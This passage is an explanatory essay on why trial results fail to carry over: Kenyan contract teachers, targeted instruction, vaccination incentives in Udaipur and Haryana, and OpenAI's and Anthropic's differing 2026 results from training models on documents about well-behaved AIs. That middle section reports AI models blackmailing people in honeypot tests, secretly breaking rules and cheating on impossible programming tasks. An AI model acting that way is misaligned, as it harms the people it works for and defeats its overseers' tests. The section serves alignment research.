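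Bold and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in the 2013 version. They write that the trial tested a whole organisation, with its monitoring, payroll, careers and political pressures, and that the contract teacher was only the visible part. They expect the organisation to matter much less for programmes that work through biology. A deworming pill kills worms whoever hands it out, and Kenya's government has run a large deworming campaign successfully.

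### Governments can deliver

The earlier evidence included a government success in Andhra Pradesh, so sorting it by type of employer would not have shown that charities succeed and governments fail. J-PAL's *Extra Contract Teachers in Andhra Pradesh, India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the teachers were hired through the state's usual procedure and that the researchers designed the trial to test the government's policy "as is".

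The Kenyan trial also cannot separate the effect of government delivery from the effect of the programme's size. The union fought the government's plan to hire 18,000 teachers, but it might not have opposed a ministry that quietly hired 64. World Vision worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had tried to hire 18,000.

Some versions of the contract seem to have worked even under the ministry. Scores rose by 0.53 SD where the ministry's contract combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the school committee. The charity's best combination used local hiring instead and raised scores by 0.81 SD. However, each figure comes from a group of four schools, and in the 2013 version of the paper, which weighted the groups differently, none of the variations had a significant effect on scores. The national programme left out the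 committee training. It is plausible that committees need it, but this trial is weak evidence that they do.

Some of the ministry's problems were visible beforehand. About a quarter of civil-service teachers were absent when the researchers first visited the schools in 2009, and in 2007 Kenya's anti-corruption commission had estimated that 32,000 "ghost teachers" were on the payroll, or 14 percent of the total. Anyone planning to rely on the same payroll and inspectors could have expected late salaries and missed visits. It would have been much harder to predict that the union's campaign would affect how much effort a few dozen temporary teachers put into their work.

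### Effects as offered and as received

The Kenyan trial compared two implementers of the same programme. In *Implementation Matters*, Angrist and Meager asked whether differences in delivery could explain why another programme's results varied so much across trials.

The programme, targeted instruction, groups pupils by what they can do instead of by age or grade. A typical third-grade syllabus may call for division when only a tenth of the class can divide. Under targeted instruction, a child who cannot yet add joins others at the same level and learns to add. The Indian charity Pratham developed the best-known version. Reported effects range from 0.07 to 0.78 standard deviations, and a ministry would want to know which end to expect.

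Some of the range comes from two ways of reporting the same result. Suppose a lottery picks 100 pupils, a charity offers them extra lessons, and 40 of them come. The lessons raise the score of each pupil who comes by 0.5 SD and do nothing for the other 60. The average effect across all 100 is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2 SD

Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect. It is the effect of the programme as offered. Dividing it by take-up, the share of pupils who came, gives the treatment-on-the-treated effect, or the effect as received:

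0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 SD

Researchers can't find the second figure by comparing pupils who came with those who stayed away, because the pupils who came were probably keener. The division avoids this problem because it starts from the lottery's comparison. But it assumes that the offer has no effect on pupils who stay away. If they benefited too, for example because their ordinary classes became smaller, 0.5 SD would be too high.

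Angrist and Meager obtained the original data from eight programmes in India and Kenya, with nearly 75,000 pupils, and calculated both effects for each. Take-up ranged from 8 to 90 percent. The averages were:

| Who taught | Programmes | As offered | As received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteachers | 3 | 0.07 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Volunteers | 5 | 0.24 SD | 0.76 SD |

The range of 0.07 to 0.78 SD appears to mix the two kinds of effect, because in these calculations 0.07 matches an effect as offered and 0.78 an effect as received. The programmes' effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.43 SD as offered and from 0.18 to 0.78 SD as received.

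The effects of offering the volunteer-run programmes were spread over the whole range from 0.04 to 0.43 SD, but in four of the five, the effect on children who attended was between 0.74 and 0.78 SD. The effect in the fifth was 0.47 SD, although only 8 percent of children attended, so the true figure could be anywhere from −0.26 to 1.20 SD. Pupils' starting level explained little of the variation.

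The four estimates probably agree so closely partly by chance. Estimates this imprecise would not normally fall within 0.04 SD of each other, even if the true effects were identical. Dividing by take-up magnifies the margin of error along with the effect, which makes real differences between programmes harder to detect. Angrist and Meager's preferred method of pooling the trials, which allows for uncertainty about take-up, gives a more cautious average of 0.42 SD for teachers and volunteers together.

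They also left out some programmes in which monitoring had shown that no targeted instruction took place, including one in the Indian state of Uttarakhand. Excluding them makes sense if the question is what the method does when someone uses it, but those failures are among the most relevant cases for a ministry that wants to know what will happen after it announces the policy.

In Kenya a lottery assigned the implementers, but the volunteers and teachers compared here worked in different programmes, often in different states and years. The volunteers may be better at this kind of teaching, or their programmes may have had other advantages. Angrist and Meager regard the size of the difference between volunteers and teachers as an open question.

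### Turning up and doing it properly

A pupil can attend every lesson of a programme that the teacher isn't really following. Angrist and Meager therefore distinguish take-up from fidelity, which in their data is how often teachers actually grouped pupils by level. They treat the observed effect as a product:

observed effect = take-up × fidelity × effect under full delivery

If half the pupils come and teachers group them properly half the time, a programme that could achieve 0.8 SD achieves 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 SD. An observed effect of zero may therefore mean that the idea is bad or that nobody carried it out, and no one can tell which without a record of delivery. Of the recent education trials that Angrist and Meager reviewed, only 12 percent reported either delivery or the effect on pupils who received the programme.

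They estimate that targeted instruction achieves about 0.85 SD with high fidelity, but only three programmes had recorded fidelity, and the plausible range is about 0.4 to 1.4 SD. The formula also assumes that half the fidelity produces half the effect. This may be roughly true of grouping pupils, where each well-targeted lesson helps a little, but it would not be true of a method with one indispensable step, such as the final rewriting of the ethical advice used to train Claude.

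When Bold and colleagues adjusted for take-up in Kenya, measured as months with a contract teacher in post, the effect of the government-run program stayed near zero. This adjustment can correct only for the parts of delivery that were measured. If the government program failed because it lacked a believable threat of dismissal, that would not show up in records of filled posts.

### An experiment on delivery in Botswana

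Programmes with better delivery had larger effects, but that need not mean that better delivery caused them. Perhaps some places have motivated schools where any programme runs smoothly and pupils learn quickly. To test this, Angrist and Meager turned to Botswana, where the government and a charity called Youth Impact had brought targeted instruction to about a fifth of primary schools by 2022. (Angrist is a co-founder of the charity.)

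The standard version there groups pupils by the hardest operation they can do: none, addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. But one child who can add may read four-digit numbers while another reads only single digits. The trial covered 1,069 pupils in 52 classes and used a lottery to choose which classes would also divide each group by the size of the numbers pupils could read. The finer grouping cost only a few cents more.

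It improved pupils' ability to recognise numbers by 0.22 SD, about twice what a successful education programme typically achieves. That estimate adjusts for pupils' starting level. Without the adjustment, it is 0.21 SD and no longer statistically significant, because the sample has only 52 classes.

This is fairly good evidence that the details of delivery can affect learning, but weaker evidence about the failures in the earlier trials. The trial measured the same skill used to form the new groups, so a gain there may not mean a gain in arithmetic generally. The classes were also already following the standard method reasonably well, and the trial gave them a more refined version. Persuading reluctant teachers to group pupils at all, or absent children to attend, is a different problem.

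### Predicting delivery in the next place

A sceptic could say that adjusting for delivery explains a failure but does little to help a ministry forecast a programme's effect. A ministry can only offer a programme, so it gets the effect as offered. If the effect as received were 0.76 SD everywhere, as it was for the volunteers, the ministry would get 0.68 SD with take-up of 90 percent and 0.06 SD with take-up of 8 percent. Its forecast would be hardly any narrower than before, because it would now have to predict take-up instead.

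The objection is right about the forecast, but take-up is much easier to measure than an effect on test scores. A ministry can count attendance in a few dozen villages within weeks, with no control group or exams. It can also respond to low attendance, for example by changing the time of the lessons, whereas it can do little about an effect that is small for unknown reasons. Knowing that a programme failed because nobody came at least keeps a ministry from abandoning a method that works.

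The effect as received describes the pupils who came in the original trials. If a ministry raises attendance, the additional children may gain more or less than those pupils did. Delivery can also vary within a single programme. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) tested a well-established American programme on 2,528 students in two school districts. It had little effect on graduation overall, but the results varied between sites and over time, as did how and when staff delivered it. A count from one site in one year may therefore be a poor guide to other sites or years.

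The count also has to come from the organisation that will run the programme. Kenya's ministry could have learned little about its own attendance and payroll from World Vision's records. A small pilot run by the ministry would have revealed the late salaries, but probably not the effect of the union's campaign, which began only when the government planned to hire thousands of contract teachers.

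## Training on documents about good AI behaviour, tested in two laboratories

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from training language models on machine-written documents about well-behaved AIs. The benefit was large and lasted at Anthropic, but at OpenAI most of the benefit had disappeared by the end of training. Unlike the two employers in the Kenyan trial, which used the same contract, the companies used different documents, and nearly everything else about their experiments differed too.

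### Why documents might change behaviour

Synthetic document training means training a model on machine-written texts that resemble its pretraining data, such as articles, lectures and stories. The model learns to predict each next word, as in pretraining, rather than to respond to users. Developers usually do this late in pretraining or just after it, before training the model to be an assistant, and call the stage midtraining.

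The hypothesis is that a model told to act as an AI assistant draws on what it has read about AIs. If most of those AIs deceive people or resist being shut down, the model will tend to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, and Kutasov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Claude's blackmail. If the hypothesis is right, training a model on documents about AIs that behave well should improve its behaviour.

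In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model from Meta rated the documents on many subjects as very likely machine-written, yet still changed its beliefs after training on them. The format of the documents seems to matter more than whether the model thinks they are genuine. When Kutasov's team turned documents about Claude's constitution into questions and answers, models learned the facts less well. The team suspects that training on answers can teach a model that the assistant makes things up on that subject, rather than that the answers are true.

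### The original result

Tice's team trained language models from scratch, varying only what the models read about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team tested them on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

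For 2,671 of the questions, the team had other models write documents in which an AI faced a similar situation. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. In the models that received them, the documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

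| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AIs worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through further training on conversations. After this training, and with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading them throughout, so a developer could use the method on an existing model.

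The textbook questions are a fairly mild test of transfer. They had no matching documents, but they shared the other questions' format and covered the same kinds of dilemma. A model can also pick the better of two options without being able to behave well through a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their models did not undergo the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach reasoning.

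### OpenAI's three versions of a model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents in a larger model with more modern training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 documents about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had the same supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

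On Tice's own questions, the version that had read about aligned AIs did best of the three and the one that had read about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions also behaved much better than Tice's models, so they had less room to improve.

The researchers then ran seven tests in chat form, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models and of deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use. On five of the seven, training on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AIs made little difference. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better.

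Finally, the models worked as agents on tasks where they could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. The version trained on the aligned documents did best on some of these tasks and worst on another, and the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

Both versions with documents did at least as well as the version without them on every chat test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI misbehaviour, whether the AI gives in to temptation or resists it, make the subject more prominent to the model. Their design lets us separate this effect of the topic from the effect of the good examples:

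effect of content = score with aligned documents − score with misaligned documents

effect of topic = average score with either kind of document − score with none

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the versions behave well 80, 78 and 60 percent of the time. The content then contributes 2 points and the topic 19. A study without the misaligned documents would have found a gain of 20 points and credited it to the good examples. (The second formula assumes that good and bad examples push behaviour equally far in opposite directions, which may not be true.)

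The other exception among the chat tests was a version of the blackmail scenario that Anthropic had used. The model trained on aligned documents behaved best in it, and the model with no documents behaved worst. This was the closest the two laboratories came to running the same test, and OpenAI's result agreed in direction with Anthropic's.

### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's documents were blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about Claude's constitution, and some were neutral or critical. Kutasov and colleagues combined them with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't mention the situations in the test.

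In the team's first experiment, stories alone had worked with only 14 million tokens. The team later wrote about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Blackmail kept falling as the team added documents, up to 350 million tokens.

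The benefit of the constitution documents lasted when the team gave a smaller model further safety training by reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that documents and safety training work well together, but weak evidence that the benefit would last through long training on something else.

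Anthropic also compared models trained on its documents only with models trained without them, not with models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. Some of the fall in blackmail could therefore be due to training on the topic of AI behaviour, regardless of what the documents said about it. Experimental models with better knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the content mattered. However, these models had generally been trained on more documents, so they had also had more exposure to the topic.

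### The same examples, two sets of values

A third set of experiments, published in the same month as Anthropic's, tested how training on documents affects what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with a model spec, a document much like Claude's constitution. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing the spec, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a smaller set of example conversations.

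In their simplest demonstration, the fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. One Llama model was first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. After identical fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, the first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

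The cheese conversations, like the coin game's standard levels, are equally consistent with two goals. Li's team left the conversations ambiguous and changed the documents the model was trained on beforehand.

The researchers then tried the method on honeypot tests from the same family as the blackmail scenario. They used two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned them only on single exchanges with a user:

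| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Adding the documents reduced misbehaviour a great deal in the older model but much less in the newer one, where fine-tuning on written reasoning had already removed most of it. With far more of that fine-tuning, the newer model's misbehaviour fell to nearly zero with or without the documents.

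Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently repeated much of this work in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They retrained Qwen2.5 and measured a misbehaviour rate of 6 percent, very close to the original figure. When they replaced 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the spec, the rate rose to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents, so the documents still helped. When 20 percent of the examples contradicted the spec, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as the original model had before either stage of training.

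The cheese result was harder to repeat. Baines and colleagues tested whether documents and fine-tuning together did more than the sum of their separate effects, using six models and both sets of values. The combined effect was clear in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and unclear in five. Llama showed it for America but not for affordability, and Mistral's Nemo model did the reverse. These were single training runs, and the original data and scoring code were only partly available, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

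### One name for several treatments

The closest parallel to the Kenyan trial is between Tice's study and OpenAI's, which used the same documents in different models with different later training. The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is looser:

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI chooses an aligned action | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories |
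| Amount | About 340 million tokens | From 14 to about 350 million tokens |
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Small and medium-sized Claude models |
| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety training | General transcripts, and in one experiment harmlessness tasks |
| Main tests | Multiple-choice questions, chat, agents | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, automated assessment |

The two experiments roughly match only in the amount of text they used. OpenAI's researchers wondered whether 340 million tokens had been too few, but Anthropic saw an effect with a small fraction of that. If OpenAI did use too little text, then its particular documents or its later training required more.

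Tice's team and Anthropic both trained models on stories about good AIs, but the stories were very different. Those used by Tice's team worked much less well than its scenario documents. One set consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. It contained 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens, or about 170,000 tokens per text. Anthropic's 12,000 stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, and much of each story described the character's reasons and feelings. Tice's team suspected that its own stories devoted too many words to plot and scenery. A developer who read only that stories had failed in one study and succeeded in another would miss this difference.

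The lack of safety training may explain why the effect faded in OpenAI's experiment. The researchers left it out to measure the documents alone. But if documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, those examples are a support factor, something the documents need in order to have most of their effect. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short moral reflections into a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. The model made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only if its later training used answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

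Two findings count against this explanation. Anthropic's fall from 65 to 19 percent came after fine-tuning on general transcripts, without a special set of ethical examples. Minder and colleagues found a benefit in dilemmas only when the reflections were present from the start of pretraining. Reflections added at the end did not help, even with matching later training. That also conflicts with Tice's success with late documents, although the two teams used different texts and dilemmas.

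The method of later training may matter as well as its subject. In an invented game about assigning crews to trading ships, Baines's team used documents to teach models a charter of fair rules, then trained them on cases where following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When this later training used imitation of answers, the documents made the models follow the charter 34 percentage points more often in cases where the two gave different answers. With reinforcement learning, the gain was only 8 points. When the researchers let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

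Differences between base models are just as hard to predict. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. This worked in a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

The implementer's skill could also be part of the explanation. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that researchers spent weeks failing to get midtraining to work on Gemini 3 Flash. Their early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The method eventually improved results on most of their safety tests after they made several changes, including starting from an earlier version of the model and rewriting the documents more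 thoroughly. They did not test each change separately, so another laboratory would not know which to copy. If the researchers had stopped a few weeks earlier, they would have had a negative result for what most people would call the same method.

OpenAI's results suggest that Tice's documents do little to improve one model's behaviour as an agent after it has had reasoning training but no safety training. Anthropic's results suggest that constitution documents and stories reduce blackmail in Claude models that then receive Anthropic's later training. These findings are compatible, but a third laboratory could not use them to predict what would happen if it wrote its own documents for its own model. Kutasov's team warns that other developers' models may respond differently.

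### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A crossed experiment tests every combination of the factors that might matter. This one would need four sets of texts of equal length: Tice's aligned scenarios, Tice's misaligned scenarios, Anthropic's constitution documents with stories, and unrelated texts. The experimenters would train copies of the same base model on each set, then give half of the copies reasoning training alone and the other half both reasoning and safety training. This would take eight training runs for each base model, and they would run all the tests on every finished model. They would also have to replace Claude's name in the documents with the name of the model in training, since a model may not apply statements about Claude to itself.

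Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If the difference comes from | The experiment should show |
|---|---|
| The content of the documents | Constitution documents and stories help after either kind of later training, and the aligned scenarios after neither |
| The topic | Aligned and misaligned scenarios help equally, and unrelated texts do not help |
| The later training | Documents about good behaviour help only in models that also receive safety training |
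| The base model | The same documents and later training help some models but not others |
| The tests | The same finished model improves on blackmail but not on tasks such as impossible programming problems |

Several of these could be true at once, which is why the design needs every combination. Suppose the rates of misbehaviour for one base model were as follows (again, the figures are invented):

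| Later training | Unrelated texts | Constitution documents and stories | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Reasoning and safety | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two reductions, 25 − 2 = 23 points, and it measures how much larger the documents' effect is when safety training follows. A laboratory that tested only the conditions in the first row would report that documents barely work, while one that tested only those in the second would report a large effect. Baines's team used the same calculation to study documents and fine-tuning in its six models.

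An interaction can also arise merely because some models have less room to improve. Suppose the documents halve every model's rate of misbehaviour, from 60 to 30 percent in one model and from 10 to 5 percent in another. The interaction is then 25 percentage points, although the proportional effect is the same. The experimenters should therefore report both the percentage-point change and the proportional change, and choose tests hard enough that the better models still fail sometimes.

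The experiment would also need several base models. Using six would require 48 training runs, not counting repeats to measure the effect of chance. That is affordable with small open models, but they may respond differently from the largest ones. To find out how much the implementer's skill matters, several teams could write documents from the same constitution, and each could train its model on its own documents and on every other team's.

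OpenAI could start with one additional run, in which it trains a model on documents like Anthropic's, applies its own reasoning training and repeats its tests. If the benefit extended to the agentic tasks, the choice of documents would be the most likely reason for the earlier failure. If the benefit faded again, the likely causes would be the later training, the base model or the tests, and distinguishing among them would require the rest of the crossed experiment.

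## Lentils for vaccination and the appeal to mechanisms

A crossed experiment is slow and expensive, so ministries usually have to decide about a programme without one. Some economists and philosophers advise them to reason from the mechanism instead. If planners know the steps through which a programme worked in one place, they can check whether each step would also work in another. One of the main examples comes from north-western India, where a charity gave parents lentils for having their children vaccinated.

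### The trial in Udaipur

Vaccines were free in the villages of Udaipur district, Rajasthan, but fewer than 2 percent of children aged one to three had received all the recommended ones. The full course took at least five visits to a health centre, where 45 percent of nurses were absent on any given workday, and parents could not predict when. *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) compared two remedies.

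They worked with Seva Mandir, a charity that had been active in the area for over 50 years. A lottery gave 30 villages a vaccination camp at a fixed time every month. Another 30 got the same camps, and parents there also received a kilo of raw lentils at each vaccination and a set of metal plates when the child finished the course. The lentils were worth about 40 rupees, or three quarters of a day's wage, and the plates about 75 rupees. The remaining 74 villages got neither camps nor gifts. In the 60 villages with camps, a social worker told mothers about them, and the charity checked the nurses' attendance with dated photographs.

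The researchers surveyed families about 18 months later:

| Children aged one to three | No programme | Camps | Camps with lentils and plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully immunised | 6% | 18% | 39% |
| With a scar from the tuberculosis vaccine, given early in the course | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost per fully immunised child | – | $55.83 | $27.94 |

The lentils halved the cost per child because a camp had to stay open for three hours however few children came. Camps without lentils gave an average of 4.5 vaccinations a day and camps with them 13.4, so the same salaries covered more children. (The paper's abstract gives the two costs the wrong way round.)

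Most of these figures rest on what mothers remembered. The camps' own records cover only children who had at least one injection there, and they show a smaller difference. Of those children, 67 percent finished the course at camps that offered lentils and 48 percent at camps that did not. The trial did not offer lentils in any village without a reliable camp, so it could not show what effect they have where the nurse often fails to turn up.

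Judging by the scars, lentils did not bring more families to the early vaccinations. They did keep families coming back for the later ones. Banerjee and colleagues infer that parents had no strong objection to vaccines and were putting off a slightly inconvenient errand, which the lentils made slightly rewarding. This pattern is evidence against the idea that lentils won over parents who distrusted vaccines. It is weaker evidence of procrastination, because parents who had calmly decided that the later visits weren't worth half a day would have behaved the same way.

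### Four questions for the next place

Rachel Glennerster, who helped to run the trial, and Mary Ann Bates, her colleague at J-PAL, describe how to use such a result elsewhere in the Stanford Social Innovation Review article *The Generalizability Puzzle*. They recommend answering four questions:

1. What are the steps by which the programme is supposed to work?
2. Do the local conditions for those steps hold here?
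3. How strong is the general evidence that people will change their behaviour in the way required?
4. Can someone here deliver the programme well?

Planners who ask the third question can use much more evidence. Bates and Glennerster counted only one rigorous trial of incentives for childhood vaccination. But more than half a dozen trials, covering six preventive health products in five countries, had found that a small price cut could raise demand sharply. If lentils work the way a price cut does, all of those trials are relevant. Cartwright would call this a move up the ladder of abstraction, from "lentils" to "a small reward that the family values".

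In Rwanda the first two questions were enough. The government was interested in a Kenyan programme that showed teenagers a ten-minute video and statistics on the higher rates of HIV among older men. In the Kenyan trial, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent, supposedly because girls had not known that these men were riskier. A two-week survey in Rwanda found that most girls already knew this. But students greatly overestimated the risk from men of any age, and 42 percent thought that over a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when under 2 percent did. Accurate statistics might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer, so J-PAL did not recommend the programme. Bates and Glennerster admit that they have little evidence of why the programme worked in Kenya, and cannot rule out that it would have worked in Rwanda too.

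For the vaccination programme, they considered the Indian state of Haryana, the Pakistani city of Karachi, and Sierra Leone. All three had the telling pattern in which most children got at least one vaccine but many did not finish the course. In the districts of Haryana that J-PAL studied, 86 percent of children aged 12 to 23 months had received at least three vaccines, but only about 40 percent had received all of them. Government nurses already held free monthly vaccination camps in the villages. The general evidence about prices applied there as it did anywhere else, and officials could send parents phone credit instead of transporting lentils. So the answers to all four questions were favourable.

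Delivering incentives looked harder in Sierra Leone, where few poor rural families had mobile money. Aid agencies there wanted to give mothers fortified food, and the next step was to find out whether handing it out would disrupt the clinics. Bates and Glennerster write that if it did, only the local implementation would have failed, and nobody should conclude that the Udaipur result fails to generalise. This is reasonable if the question is how parents respond to incentives, but a ministry would still get only the effect of the programme as offered, as with targeted instruction.

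### What happened in Haryana

From 2016 to 2018, Banerjee, Duflo and a larger team worked with Haryana's government to test incentives, text and voice reminders, and "ambassadors" (villagers who reminded others about vaccination). There were four kinds of incentive, four ways of choosing ambassadors and two levels of reminders. Each of the three could also be left out, which made 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations.

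The incentives differed in total value and in how they were spread over the five visits:

| Incentive, in rupees | Each of the first three visits | Fourth visit | Fifth visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| High, flat | 90 | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Low, rising | 10 | 60 | 160 | 250 |
| High, rising | 50 | 100 | 200 | 450 |

The high flat payment was the closest to the lentils given in Udaipur. It was worth roughly a kilo of them, according to *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2021), the team's main paper on the trial. But flat payments had no effect in any combination, as J-PAL reports in *Improving Immunization Coverage Through Incentives, Reminders, and Social Networks in India*. Rising payments worked when villages also had reminders and ambassadors, and low rising payments worked as well as high ones.

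Nothing in the four answers had suggested this. A flat payment makes every visit cheaper, and the general evidence was that small price cuts have large effects. One possible explanation is that rising payments put the money at the end of the course, where parents had been dropping out. The original scheme in Udaipur also put money at the end, since the plates made the last visit worth 115 rupees, or about two days' wages. But the biggest gains there came at the third and fourth vaccinations, before the plates. Another possibility is that too few parents in Haryana knew about the money. Neighbours can see a bag of lentils but not phone credit, and J-PAL suggests that the ambassadors helped by spreading the news. Both explanations came after the result, and the trial did not test either.

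In villages without any of the additions, nurses gave an average of 7.32 measles vaccinations a month. Measles is the last vaccine in the course, so the team used it as a sign of full immunisation. Combining rising incentives, reminders and ambassadors added 4.02 a month, or 55 percent. This was the best of 75 combinations, so some of its lead was probably luck. Correcting for this reduces the estimated increase to 3.26 a month, or 44 percent.

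The costs also differed. In Udaipur, lentils had halved the cost per fully immunised child. In Haryana, every package with incentives cost more per vaccination, on average, than the ordinary service, and the most cost-effective package was reminders and ambassadors without payment to parents. The saving in Udaipur had depended on filling nearly empty camps, and Haryana's camps were probably busier to begin with.

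These averages conceal large differences between villages. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to sort the villages into five groups by the predicted effect of the full package, then measured the effect in each group with held-out data. In the group that benefited most, where immunisation had been low, the package added about 13 measles vaccinations a month, raising the total roughly sixfold. There and in the next group, it was not detectably more expensive per vaccination than the ordinary service. In some villages where immunisation had been higher, the package reduced vaccinations.

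The Udaipur paper correctly warned that incentives might achieve less where more children were already immunised, but it did not predict that they could do harm. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that the package may have weakened some parents' own motivation to immunise their children without giving them a strong enough reason to replace it. They started with no specific theory of where the package would work best, and they advise governments to pilot such programmes in the relevant setting first.

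In MIT's *Study in India shows several tactics together boost vaccination against deadly diseases* (2025), Duflo, who worked on both trials, describes Haryana as a replication of the Rajasthan result. In both, incentives had very large effects where immunisation was low. But the mechanism may have differed. In Haryana, villages with low immunisation also gained most on one of the earliest vaccines, under both rising incentives and the full package. In Udaipur, lentils had made no difference that early. The payments in Haryana may therefore have persuaded families to start the course, which the lentils had not done.

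Incentives were less successful in Zimbabwe, where neither conditional nor unconditional cash transfers significantly increased the number of children with complete vaccination records. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence*, a review of ways to raise vaccination in poorer countries, gives two reasons. Mobile teams often brought the vaccines to people, so cash did little to improve access, and families sometimes received the conditional payments without meeting the conditions. Anyone who had asked Bates and Glennerster's second and fourth questions with these possibilities in mind would have considered both problems.

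### The extrapolator's circle

The second question is awkward to answer. The surest way for planners in a new district to find out whether lentils would bring parents back to the clinic is to offer lentils there and count the parents who return. But then they would have the answer from their own district and no longer need the trial in Udaipur.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Extrapolating is worthwhile only if we cannot study the new population fully. But to justify it, we have to know that the two populations are alike in the ways that matter, and it isn't obvious how we could know that without already knowing how the cause acts in the new one.

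Steel's answer is that we can compare the mechanisms at a few points instead of all of them. His main example, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and an experiment on people would be unethical. So scientists compared how the three species process the poison:

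aflatoxin → first stage of metabolism → second stage of metabolism → damaged DNA → cancer

The first stage was similar in mice, rats and humans. At the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans did not. The characteristic mutations that followed in living rats also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse, although nobody had traced the whole process in a person.

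The method, which Steel calls comparative process tracing, saves work in two ways. Researchers need to compare the populations only at stages where they are likely to differ, such as metabolism. They can save more work if the cause can reach the outcome only through one late stage, such as DNA damage. If the poison damages human DNA as it does rat DNA, any differences at earlier stages were not large enough to stop it. The scientists therefore did not have to study each of those stages in humans, and they relied on the rats for evidence that the damaged DNA leads to cancer.

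This works only if researchers already know where differences are likely and that no other route leads to the outcome. Biologists can often learn this from decades of work on related species. Planners of social programmes know much less about where two districts are likely to differ, and the team in Haryana did not expect the flat payments to fail. Even for aflatoxin, the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the scientists escaped the circle.

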